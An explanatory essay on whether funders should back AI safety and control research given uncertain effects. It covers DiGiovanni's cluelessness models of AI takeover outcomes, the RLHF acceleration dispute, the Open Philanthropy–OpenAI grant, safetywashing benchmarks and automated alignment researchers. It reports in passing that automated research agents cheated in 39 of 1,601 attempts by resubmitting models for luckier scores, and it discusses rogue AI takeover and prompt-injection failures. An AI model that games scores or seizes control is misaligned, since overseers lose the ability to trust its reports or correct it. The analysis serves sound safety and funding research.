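- **Benevolent:** Relatively benevolent humans do so.
- **Malevolent:** Relatively malevolent humans do so.
- **Other:** Anything else happens.

The model assumes that the research changes how likely these outcomes are but not how good each would be. If Δp(*h*) is the change in the probability of outcome *h* and V(*h*) is its value, the research is worth

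Σ Δp(*h*) × V(*h*),

compared with doing nothing. He uses these ranges:

| Outcome | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent | Whatever makes the four changes sum to 0 | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

DiGiovanni calls these figures wild guesses. He invented them because, in his view, nobody has any reason to prefer narrower ranges. He then picks combinations from within the ranges to show how the sign can change. In the first two, only the value of the benevolent future differs:

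| | Rogue | Benevolent | Malevolent | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | −0.020 | +0.010 | +0.001 | +0.009 | 0 |
| Value, first combination | 0.7 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0 | |
| Change × value | −0.0140 | +0.0200 | −0.0002 | 0 | **+0.0058** |
| Value, second combination | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | |
| Change × value | −0.0140 | +0.0020 | −0.0002 | 0 | **−0.0122** |

The research can do harm even if benevolent humans would manage the future better than AI systems. If the AI systems' future is worth 0.7, the benevolent future must be worth 1.42 for the research to break even. If the benevolent future is worth 1.0, the total is −0.0042, because only half of the probability taken from the rogue outcome goes to the benevolent one, and most of the rest goes to outcomes worth nothing.

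The other combinations concern implementation. In one pair, the total is +0.0005 if the research lowers the probability of an AI takeover by half a percentage point, and −0.0045 if it raises it by the same amount. In another, the research lowers that probability by 0.2 points in both cases. The total is +0.0010 if all of the shifted probability goes to the benevolent future, but −0.0003 if four-fifths of it goes to "other", which has a value of −0.2 in this pair. The six totals average about −0.0016, but this average is meaningless because DiGiovanni chose the combinations to illustrate changes of sign.

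Some funders could reject the first pair by valuing an AI-run future at 0. The two totals then become +0.0198 and +0.0018, and the research is worth funding on both. But DiGiovanni also uses a value of 0 in the pair where the research may raise the risk of a takeover, and the sign still changes. So even a funder who is confident that a takeover would be terrible has to ask whether this research makes one less likely.

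Even that may not be enough. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, an intervention moves ten percentage points of probability from the rogue outcome to the benevolent one and one point from the rogue outcome to the malevolent one. Everyone agrees that benevolent is better than rogue and rogue is better than malevolent. But if benevolent is worth 0.25, rogue 0.2 and malevolent −0.5, all within the ranges above, the intervention does more harm than good, because the first shift adds 0.005 and the second subtracts 0.007.

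These calculations show only that the sign is unknown *if* the ranges are reasonable, and the ranges don't specify which figures belong together. If every combination were allowed, the total would run from about −0.085 to +0.092. To reach the top of that range, control research would have to raise the risk of an AI takeover by a percentage point and cut the chance of a malevolent human future by 4.6 points, and nobody would fund it for that reason. The case against the research depends on whether more believable combinations also give different signs. DiGiovanni's first pair seems believable enough to make this a serious worry, but not enough to prove it.

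### What the three rules imply for the grant

Suppose the foundation's representor contains only two functions, on which the research is worth +0.0058 and −0.0122, while refusing is worth 0. Under maximality, the foundation may fund the research or refuse it. Under the worst-case rule it must refuse, and under the status quo rule it must refuse if not funding is the default. A single grant is unlikely to change the probability of a takeover by two percentage points, but the verdicts would be the same if all the changes were divided by a million.

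The rules can also have strange implications for which research to fund. Suppose a second, weaker team would have half of each effect, so that its work is worth +0.0029 or −0.0061. The better-run charity in the clinics example beat its rival on both functions, but the stronger research team is better on one function and worse on the other, so maximality gives the foundation no reason to prefer it. If the money has to go to one of the two teams, the worst-case rule selects the weaker one. The foundation has a reason to prefer a team only if it differs in some way that is good on both functions, such as being less likely to make companies complacent.

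DiGiovanni also points out that a project's sign can become unknown because it stops someone else's project of unknown sign. Suppose another grant has a sure benefit of 0.001, but its recipient hires away the people who would have done the control research. Compared with leaving them where they are, the grant is worth −0.0048 on the first function and +0.0132 on the second. The foundation would then be clueless about this grant, even though nobody disputes its direct effects.

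The worst-case rule's recommendation depends on whether one applies it to the foundation's own contribution or to the state of the world. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) draws this distinction in discussing *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for gambles with known probabilities. Suppose you will receive $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls is red, and you don't know the proportion of each. A second bet that pays $100 if the same ball is black is just as ambiguous by itself, but with both bets you are certain to receive $100. Someone who dislikes ambiguity about how much money they end up with should therefore want the second bet.

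The same can happen with a grant:

| | Function on which the world goes badly | Function on which it goes well |
|---|---|---|
| World without the grant | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| World with the grant | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Difference made | +0.01 | −0.02 |

If the foundation applies the worst-case rule to the difference it makes, it refuses the grant because of the −0.02. If it applies the rule to the state of the world, it makes the grant, because the lowest value is 0.21 with the grant and 0.20 without it. Greaves and MacAskill think that ambiguity aversion is irrational, but that an altruist who has it should apply it to the state of the world. This seems right, since people who need help don't care who caused the harm. Applying the rule this way still doesn't justify funding the control research in DiGiovanni's first pair, where the grant does harm on the function that also gives the human future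 a low value. But a foundation can't know this until it asks how good the world would be without the grant.

### Is refusing the status quo?

A funder could also defend refusal by appealing to Bewley's status quo rule, but Bewley's own case for the rule offers little support. Bewley (2002) proposed it in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, to explain economic behaviour, such as why investors avoid opportunities that are hard to evaluate and why people who disagree so seldom bet with each other. Two people who have imprecise credences and follow the rule will bet on an event only if the lowest probability one gives it is above the highest the other gives it. Bewley calls this reluctance to depart from the status quo *inertia*. He writes that it "is not a consequence of rationality", only consistent with it, and that choosing something incomparable with the status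 quo would be equally rational. On his view, then, a foundation could either refuse or fund the control research without making a mistake.

Bewley claims that inertia keeps people from choosing arbitrarily among incomparable options and protects them from money pumps. With inertia, a foundation that had approved the nets with the bonus would never have exchanged them for the wish, so it could not have ended up with the nets alone. But any default would give this protection, including a default of making the grant.

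For Bewley, rejecting a new option means carrying on with previous plans, which may or may not mean doing nothing. He offers three ways to identify a new option. An option may be new because the person gave its appearance zero probability, or it may count as new in a plan made at the beginning of life even though the person anticipated it. In the third, looser version, which he recommends for applications, people keep making rough plans and abandon one only when they judge this necessary for an improvement. If a foundation set up an AI safety programme five years ago and reserved money for it, funding this kind of research is its previous plan. The status quo rule then favours making the grant, even if the trustees have just read DiGiovanni.

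The rule is also easier to defend for an investor than for a foundation with impartial aims. An investor who turns down an obscure opportunity keeps money whose value he roughly knows. When the foundation turns down the research, AI development continues anyway, and the trustees don't know whether the world without the grant will be worth 0.2 or 1. This uncertainty doesn't change the rule's verdict, because the rule compares the two options function by function, but it removes the main reason to consider the default safe.

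A default may still be worth keeping because of who chose it. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, give the example of an employee who doesn't know how much to pay into a pension. If a well-meaning administration designed the form so that the default is what most people choose, she may be wise to accept it. Similarly, new trustees could reasonably continue a programme that better-informed predecessors set up. But "don't fund" is the default for every proposal that nobody has read yet, so it gives them almost no information about this one.

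### The argument in three premises

DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to refusing the grant as much as to making it, which is clearer in his 2026 summary of the argument. The summary has three premises:

1. **Normative:** To justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, people must in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
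2. **Conceptual:** If their understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no argument for expecting this of either action, and they should not force themselves to make a best guess.
3. **Empirical:** Their understanding of any two actions *is* that coarse.

It follows that impartial altruism gives nobody a reason to prefer one action to another. People can still care about honesty or compassion, so DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. A foundation could decide whether to fund the control research on those grounds, but it could not claim that refusing would have better consequences overall.

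Some critics object to the first premise. Soares, for example, says that people eventually have to choose, so they must turn their uncertainty into a decision. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give them a reason to choose either option. Others propose following simple rules that have worked well in the past. DiGiovanni replies that someone who follows such a rule still needs a reason to think it leads to better total consequences.

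*Unawareness as a computational constraint* accepts the idea of an idealised verdict and treats a person's present estimate as a stage in an unfinished calculation of it. It thus interprets unawareness as fragility, much as Lewis interprets complex cluelessness. DiGiovanni rejects this interpretation because he thinks the evidence doesn't support any single number, so his set of values does not represent uncertainty about a number he would reach with more thought.

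### Could the research be almost worthless?

Greaves and MacAskill deny that the foundation's representor should be wide enough for DiGiovanni's argument to work. *Strong longtermism* is, roughly, the view that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are near-best for the far future. Its defenders have to show that some far-future spending does more good than the best near-term charity, and one of their examples is AI safety work.

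Greaves and MacAskill consider how pessimistic someone would have to be to reject the example. Suppose there will be only 10¹⁴ future people in expectation, the probability of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001%, and careful spending of $1 billion would reduce that probability by only 0.001% of its value. The expected number of lives saved is

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁴,

or 0.001 for every $100. GiveWell's 2018 estimates for the malaria charity come to between 0.03 and 0.13 for the same money, so someone with these credences should prefer the nets. Greaves and MacAskill call such credences unreasonable. They also doubt that any reasonable representor contains even one function on which efforts to reduce AI risk save so few lives, though they concede that this is "less clear".

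This reply addresses the size of the benefit more than its sign. Every factor in the calculation is positive, so the result can be a very small benefit but never a harm. DiGiovanni answers that Greaves and MacAskill greatly underestimate how easily such work could backfire. Suppose that spending $1 billion has a 3 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and that its chance of causing one is 1 in 100,000 under one probability function and 5 in 100,000 under another. With 10¹⁴ future people, the expected effect of each $100 is 200 lives saved under the first function and 200 lives lost under the second. Both figures grow with the number of people who depend on the outcome.

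Greaves and MacAskill need a reason to think that success is more likely than failure on *every* reasonable function. They say it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that AI safety funding is no more likely to succeed than to be counterproductive. Their view is plausible for the funding's direct effect, since researchers who try to make AI safer presumably succeed more often than they make it more dangerous. It is less obviously true once we include how companies, governments and other researchers respond. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post would answer that many of these stories about backfiring are contrived, and that when people have looked hard for good ones without success, their failure is evidence that few exist. DiGiovanni would reply that people find hypotheses by following their own interests and those of their friends, so their failure to find a problem is only weak evidence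 about whether one exists.

### Whether the unknown effects cancel

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate unawareness by imagining longtermists in the Middle Ages, who had no idea that science would matter and might have tried to help the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence. People today may be unaware of something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill think a Bayesian can include this possibility as one more state of the world, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of". Working out what those possibilities are might change an expected value, but so might learning any other fact, and neither makes today's decision irrational.

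DiGiovanni also uses a catch-all, but he doesn't think anyone can give it a precise value. A popular way to avoid this problem is to say that the missing considerations cancel in expectation because nobody knows which way they point. DiGiovanni's summary attributes versions of this argument to MacAskill and Soares. The MacAskill remark it quotes is about effects on which people get born, where Greaves's argument from symmetry is strongest. Soares addresses the problem more directly. He says that if he has no idea what the surprises will be like and no reason to think they favour either side, he will keep his current credence but expect it to change more.

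DiGiovanni objects that the balance would not survive the next discovery. Suppose a donor supports a campaign for the welfare of digital minds and assumes that the considerations she hasn't thought of cancel. She then learns of a new one, that public sympathy for AI systems could make it easier for misaligned ones to take over. What should she now think about the rest? There are several ways to model this:

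| How she models the unknown considerations | Chance that a remaining one is bad |
|---|---|
| Either 70% or 30% of them are bad, at even odds | 58% |
| The same, but people find bad ones nine times as easily as good ones | 52% |
| There were five good ones and five bad ones | 44% |

In all three models the chance was 50% before the discovery. Afterwards it is above 50% in two and below 50% in the third, and it is hard to say which model is right. Robi Rahman, a commenter on the summary, says this is good news, because if new discoveries reveal the direction of the bias, people can correct for it and are no longer clueless. DiGiovanni replies that people do learn something from the discoveries, but that the discoveries suggest several different directions and it is unclear how to combine them.

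He seems right that exact cancelling would be a remarkable coincidence. A Bayesian can still give each model a weight and arrive at, say, 51%. But this is no longer the cancelling argument, because the unknown considerations now count slightly against the campaign, and with enough at stake a slight difference can decide the matter. Someone who dislikes DiGiovanni's conclusion is then back with Elga or Lewis, defending a precise credence. (Bracketing doesn't need the effects to cancel.)

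### If the argument applied to ordinary decisions

Ngo objects that the argument seems to prove too much. Even in fairly simple decisions, people can't model the consequences precisely and haven't thought of every possibility. They are presumably not clueless about those decisions, so it is unclear why they should be clueless about how to do good impartially.

DiGiovanni answers that coarse understanding matters only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks people can trust their intuitions about a question if they understand the relevant mechanisms well and have a good record on similar questions. When they choose a present for an old friend, the things they haven't thought of are unlikely to change the answer. They lack both the understanding and the record for the total consequences of their acts, and effective altruists have repeatedly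 discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. Someone who had never heard of misalignment, for example, might want to speed up advanced AI so that it could protect humanity from other dangers.

History is also somewhat encouraging. The essayist Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who might have guessed correctly that peace, wisdom and philosophical reflection were worth promoting. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence that such broad aims work, but he objects to it much as he does to the forecasting record, because the next two centuries depended mostly on familiar economic and social forces. Even over those two centuries, it is less clear that promoting these aims did good if one counts the animals in factory farms.

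DiGiovanni's answer to Ngo works for decisions with local aims, but it doesn't exempt ordinary acts from the argument. The choice of a present also has an unknown sign when judged by all its consequences. DiGiovanni accepts that people are probably clueless about every pair of actions judged this way, but he denies that they must judge a present by its effects on the distant future. A private person can easily agree, but a foundation that exists to do the most good impartially cannot set those effects aside without changing its purpose.

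He sets no exact point at which a decision becomes too sensitive to arbitrary details, but a funder can test particular cases by changing the figures it is least sure about. If the aim is to prevent children's deaths in the next few years, the malaria charity is worth funding at both ends of GiveWell's range. In the first combination of DiGiovanni's model, the control research stops being worth funding if the value of a benevolent human future falls from 2.0 to 1.4.

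## Research on human feedback: a safety technique that improved products

DiGiovanni lists faster AI development among the ways that control research could backfire. Something like this may already have happened with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Researchers developed it partly to make AI safer, and it later made language models much more useful to customers. It is an example of *capability-adjacent safety research*, meaning safety research that may also make AI systems more capable or speed up their development. People who know the work well still disagree about whether it has done more good than harm.

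### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to get a high score from a formula called a reward function. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. If programmers write a simple formula, the robot will often find a way to score well without doing what they wanted. Christiano and colleagues argue that being able to communicate people's real objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards addressing concerns that the systems' objectives may not match human values.

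In their method, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

exp(*R*₁) ÷ (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)),

so a clip with a score of 2 should beat a clip with a score of 1 about 73% of the time. The system practises to get high predicted scores, which produces new behaviour for people to compare. With about an hour of feedback, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

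They also had a motive other than safety. Many useful tasks have goals that are hard to specify, and solving this problem would greatly expand what reinforcement learning could do. The two motives are hard to separate because a machine that does what people want is usually both safer and more useful.

### A small model that people preferred

Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the technique to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of internet text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the models' answers. The team trained GPT-3 on the examples, trained a reward model on the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gave GPT-3's answers. They called the result InstructGPT.

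People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks.

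InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some ways but not in others. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced less toxic text when the prompt asked for respectful language. But it was no less biased, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's because it was better at following instructions.

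Ouyang and colleagues also wanted the technique to have a low "alignment tax", meaning that it should only slightly reduce the model's performance on other tasks. They expected developers to avoid safety techniques with a high tax. Companies are most likely to adopt a technique that does not make their products worse, so a funder who tries to avoid commercial side effects by rejecting everything that might help a product may end up paying for safety techniques that nobody uses.

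### A dispute about weeks

UBS estimated that ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained with human feedback, had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. Some people who worried about AI risk blamed the safety researchers who had developed the technique. One critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, that most of its success was due to human feedback, and that it had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

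Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, defended the work in 2023. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution, and that more ambitious proposals, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, need the same technical ingredients. He also thought the technique had done little to speed up AI, because training a model to imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well, and companies would have developed human feedback themselves once it mattered to their profits. His "wild guess" was that his own work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI a few days nearer.

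When the two compared figures, they disagreed less than it had seemed. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of that total. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring powerful AI one or two weeks sooner, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. He put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic estimated roughly 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards general AI than most investment does.

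Neither of them could cite a clean experiment. OpenAI had trained one version of its model on highly rated answers and the next with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. But the two versions may also have had different training data. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. He believed Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

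Another commenter objected that if companies would have developed the technique anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, the researchers are responsible for the acceleration. Christiano answered that most research only makes things happen sooner, and that this can still matter a great deal. He seems right, but the same reasoning applies to the harm. If companies would have caught up in two years, the research brought forward both better chatbots and work on harder alignment problems by two years. This makes both effects smaller without showing which is larger. Christiano concedes that part of the head start for safety was of little use, because methods like debate turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he had expected.

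### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to fund OpenAI well before any of this. In March 2017, three months before the human-feedback paper appeared, it announced a grant of $30 million, spread evenly over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The money was for general support, not for human feedback in particular. OpenAI was then a non-profit that mostly did technical research at the frontier of AI. It had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed this larger arrangement instead.

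In return, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more alignment research. Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI was "likely beneficial on its own", but said the case for the grant depended on the partnership. It expected the partnership to make safety research more respectable, improve its own understanding of the field and prepare it better for whatever happened. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

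These are reasonable arguments for wanting influence over OpenAI, but they include no estimate of how much sooner powerful AI might arrive if its leading developers had more money and a safety-minded funder's approval. The approval may have mattered more than the money. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a critical post from 2017, argues that if $30 million was not a meaningful amount to OpenAI, then OpenAI really received an endorsement of its approach to safety. By the post's count, the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. If the post is right about the endorsement, most of the good and harm came from the relationship, and giving half as much money might have changed neither.

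Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were among its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Both men co-wrote the human-feedback paper. Few other people knew enough to give this advice, and these ties don't show that it was wrong. But people tend to think well of their own work, and this bias can make a guess about whether a project does more good than harm less accurate than a coin flip.

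Later opinions of the grant differ as much as opinions of human feedback. Karnofsky has acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world overall. One defender replies that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, and that it is hard to show what any single board member has changed. A harsher critic wants independent parties to re-examine every major decision that the people involved took part in. Those reviewers could find out what Karnofsky did on the board much more easily than what the board would have done without him.

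### What a month costs

An illustrative calculation shows where these disagreements matter. Suppose that some safety research lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points but also brings powerful AI one month nearer. The lost month has a cost because people have less time to prepare. If each lost month raises the probability of catastrophe by *m* percentage points, the net reduction is

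0.10 − *m*.

The research is therefore worth funding, compared with doing nothing, only if *m*, the loss from a month, is less than 0.10 points. If the trustees think *m* could be anything from 0.02 to 0.30, the net effect ranges from +0.08 to −0.20. Maximality then permits them to fund the research or refuse it, while the worst-case rule requires them to refuse.

All these figures are invented, but they can be combined with the range of estimates for ChatGPT to show how much the size of the acceleration matters:

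| Powerful AI arrives sooner by | Net effect if a month costs 0.02 | Net effect if a month costs 0.30 | Break-even cost of a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | +0.10 | +0.03 | 0.43 |
| 1 month | +0.08 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| 16 weeks | +0.03 | −1.00 | 0.03 |
| 6 months | −0.02 | −1.70 | 0.02 |

If the research brings powerful AI less than about ten days nearer, it is worth funding over the whole range, and the trustees don't need to agree on how much harm a month does. If it brings powerful AI more than five months nearer, it is harmful over the whole range. Between these limits, whether it does more good than harm depends on *m*. As with DiGiovanni's figures, scaling both effects down to the size of one grant doesn't change these conclusions.

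The range for *m* could also be wrong. Christiano argues that if researchers had avoided human feedback, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then changed course more abruptly when they noticed. He thinks effects like this cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. If they cancel four-fifths of it, the estimated loss from a month falls from 0.30 points to 0.06, and the research in the second row comes out at +0.04. But the critic also expected a race between Google and Microsoft to be harder to regulate, a harm not included in a count of months.

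### Why looking back doesn't settle it

Much of what was uncertain in 2017 is now known. Human feedback worked on language models, a product that used it became extremely popular, and companies invested heavily in AI. These facts don't settle which side was right, because they mainly help estimate one part of the calculation, the size of the acceleration, and even that requires a comparison with a world nobody has observed. Christiano and the critic saw the same product succeed, but their estimates still differed several-fold.

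The final outcome will not settle the matter either, because a catastrophe is almost as likely on one figure as on the other. Suppose the probability of catastrophe would have been 10% without the research. The research lowered it to 9.92% on the optimistic figure and raised it to 10.20% on the pessimistic one. Someone who gives the two figures equal credence and then learns that there was no catastrophe should raise their credence in the optimistic figure from 50% to only 50.08%. Survivors of a catastrophe should lower theirs to 49.3%.

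Hindsight about the grant has the same limits, and a good decision can also turn out badly. Open Philanthropy planned to ask, at the end of the three years, whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. These were the right questions, but to answer them a reviewer had to judge the value of having such a company at the frontier, which was already in dispute when the grant was made.

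A funder considering similar research today can still ask which of the three inputs a study might narrow. The harm from losing a month is the least promising, because it depends on what governments and researchers would do with the extra time, and nobody can observe the same decade both with and without it. Studies can measure whether a technique fixes a particular failure, but estimating how much this lowers the probability of catastrophe requires further judgement. The size of the acceleration is the most promising, because researchers can train the same model with and without a technique and compare the results. Such a study is most useful to a funder when the acceleration could be either above or below the ten-day limit.

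### Do safety scores measure safety?

Before weighing a technique's benefit against its downsides, the funder needs some assurance that it improves safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capability. "Safetywashing" means passing off improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of several dozen language models on tests of general ability, such as mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge. They then gave each model a single capability score, based on the combination of tests that varied most across the models. For the 26 models trained as chatbots or to follow instructions, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. The team ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation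 between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
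| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two tests of general ability was 67.5%, so MT-Bench tracked capability about as closely as the capability tests tracked one another. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena both measure roughly what people prefer, and InstructGPT's best-known result was also based on human preferences. A company could improve its score on such a benchmark by training a larger model, without doing what most people would call safety research. On sycophancy, however, larger and more capable models did worse, so someone who reduces it has probably achieved something that scale alone would not have produced.

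These results describe models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations may have changed since. A high correlation across models means that more capable models tend to have better safety scores, but a funder needs to know whether a technique for improving the score also makes a model more capable. Finding that out requires comparing the same model before and after applying the technique.

Even this comparison might miss the main effect. The critics mainly argued that human feedback made models more useful, which attracted customers and then investment. A funder who looked only at standard tests of language ability might have concluded that it didn't speed up AI at all. After training with human feedback, InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several of those tests, and the team had to change the training to recover most of the loss. Christiano largely agrees with the critics about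 the mechanism. He thinks human feedback did little for the capabilities that make AI dangerous and affected them mainly by making AI systems more useful. The disagreement is about how much investment followed, which a benchmark can't measure.

### When AI systems do the safety research

The same question now arises about using AI systems to do alignment research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic observes that the most advanced models already help develop their successors, and asks whether they can help alignment researchers in the same way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report an experiment on ten problems that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and making up facts.

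For each problem, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for about 30 minutes. The agents shared their results and kept trying for up to two days. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks' own data. On all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains were similar on models up to 4.7 times larger.

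Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents' methods closed an average of 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score across several runs, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because they could make more than a hundred attempts and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

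This could make safety research much cheaper, which is a strong argument for funding it. It could also improve products, as human feedback did. Several of the ten problems, such as inventing facts and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document, make products worse as well as less safe, so fixing them should help to sell the products. In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. If safety training is part of what delays a new model, making it this cheap may bring the next model sooner. The agents could presumably also improve capability scores by proposing a method, testing it and trying again, and Anthropic has released the software for anyone to use.

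When Chen and colleagues checked the effect on capability, they were looking for losses. They rejected a method if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but would have accepted one that made it much better at all three. This is sensible for a company that wants a low alignment tax. A funder worried about acceleration also needs to know about gains, and could make the grant conditional on researchers reporting them as carefully as losses. Given the history of InstructGPT, the funder might also ask whether the method would let a company release something it otherwise couldn't.

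The benefit is uncertain because the agents need a score to improve, and the most dangerous failures may be ones that nobody has learned to measure. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated research is riskier where people can't easily judge the results, because mistakes may go unnoticed. Even in this experiment, 39 of 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Chen's team also worries that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, since it is easier to get feedback on whether a model is capable than on whether it will behave well over several days of independent work.

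Suppose automation doubles the benefit of the research from 0.10 to 0.20 percentage points, but the same tools bring powerful AI three months closer instead of one. The research now breaks even if each month of acceleration does about 0.07 points of harm, down from 0.10, so the case for funding it is weaker even though more safety research gets done.

A funder can improve its odds by choosing problems that companies have little reason to solve. Christiano thinks each project on human feedback needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He favours work on failures too rare to show up in ordinary training, and on questions where people can't tell whether a model's answer is right. Chen and colleagues suggest similar projects, such as predicting which new failures the next generation of models will have. Companies are less likely to do this work without a grant, and the results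 are less likely to help sell a product, so a grant should do more good and accelerate AI development less. But such projects usually have no benchmark, which makes it harder to tell whether they have worked.

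## Holding the money until more is known

A foundation that can't tell whether a grant for safety research would do more good than harm can keep the money and decide in a few years. By then, somebody may have measured how much the research speeds up AI, or found a better use for the money. Environmental economists worked out the basic argument for waiting in the 1970s, and some donors have since created a fund that may wait for decades before spending its money. Whether a foundation should wait depends mainly on how much it would learn and how much of the opportunity would disappear in the meantime.

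### Keeping the choice open

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between building on a piece of land and preserving it, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. An owner can preserve the land this year and still build on it next year, but can't get the wild land back after building.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Let 1 stand for developed land and 0 for preserved land, let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the net benefits in the two periods, and let θ be facts that the owner learns just before the second period. Building now is worth

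*B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, θ)],

and waiting is worth

*B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}].

The maximum appears only in the expression for waiting, because only an owner who has waited can still choose the better use. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, simply compared the average future benefit of each use. That leaves out the value of choosing after learning, which is

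E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}.

Economists call the value of being able to learn more before making an irreversible commitment *quasi-option value*. It can't be negative, for the same reason that free information can't hurt the agent in Good's theorem. According to the OECD, it matters when a decision combines uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and a chance to learn more.

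The clinics, worth +10 or −8 at even odds, have an expected value of 1 if the foundation funds them today. Choosing after a free study that is right 80% of the time is worth 3.2. If the study takes time and the foundation loses a share *d* of the opportunity while it waits, the clinics can do only 1 − *d* times as much good or harm, and waiting is worth 3.2(1 − *d*). Waiting without the study would be worth 1 − *d*, so the quasi-option value is 2.2(1 − *d*), which is positive as long as any of the opportunity remains.

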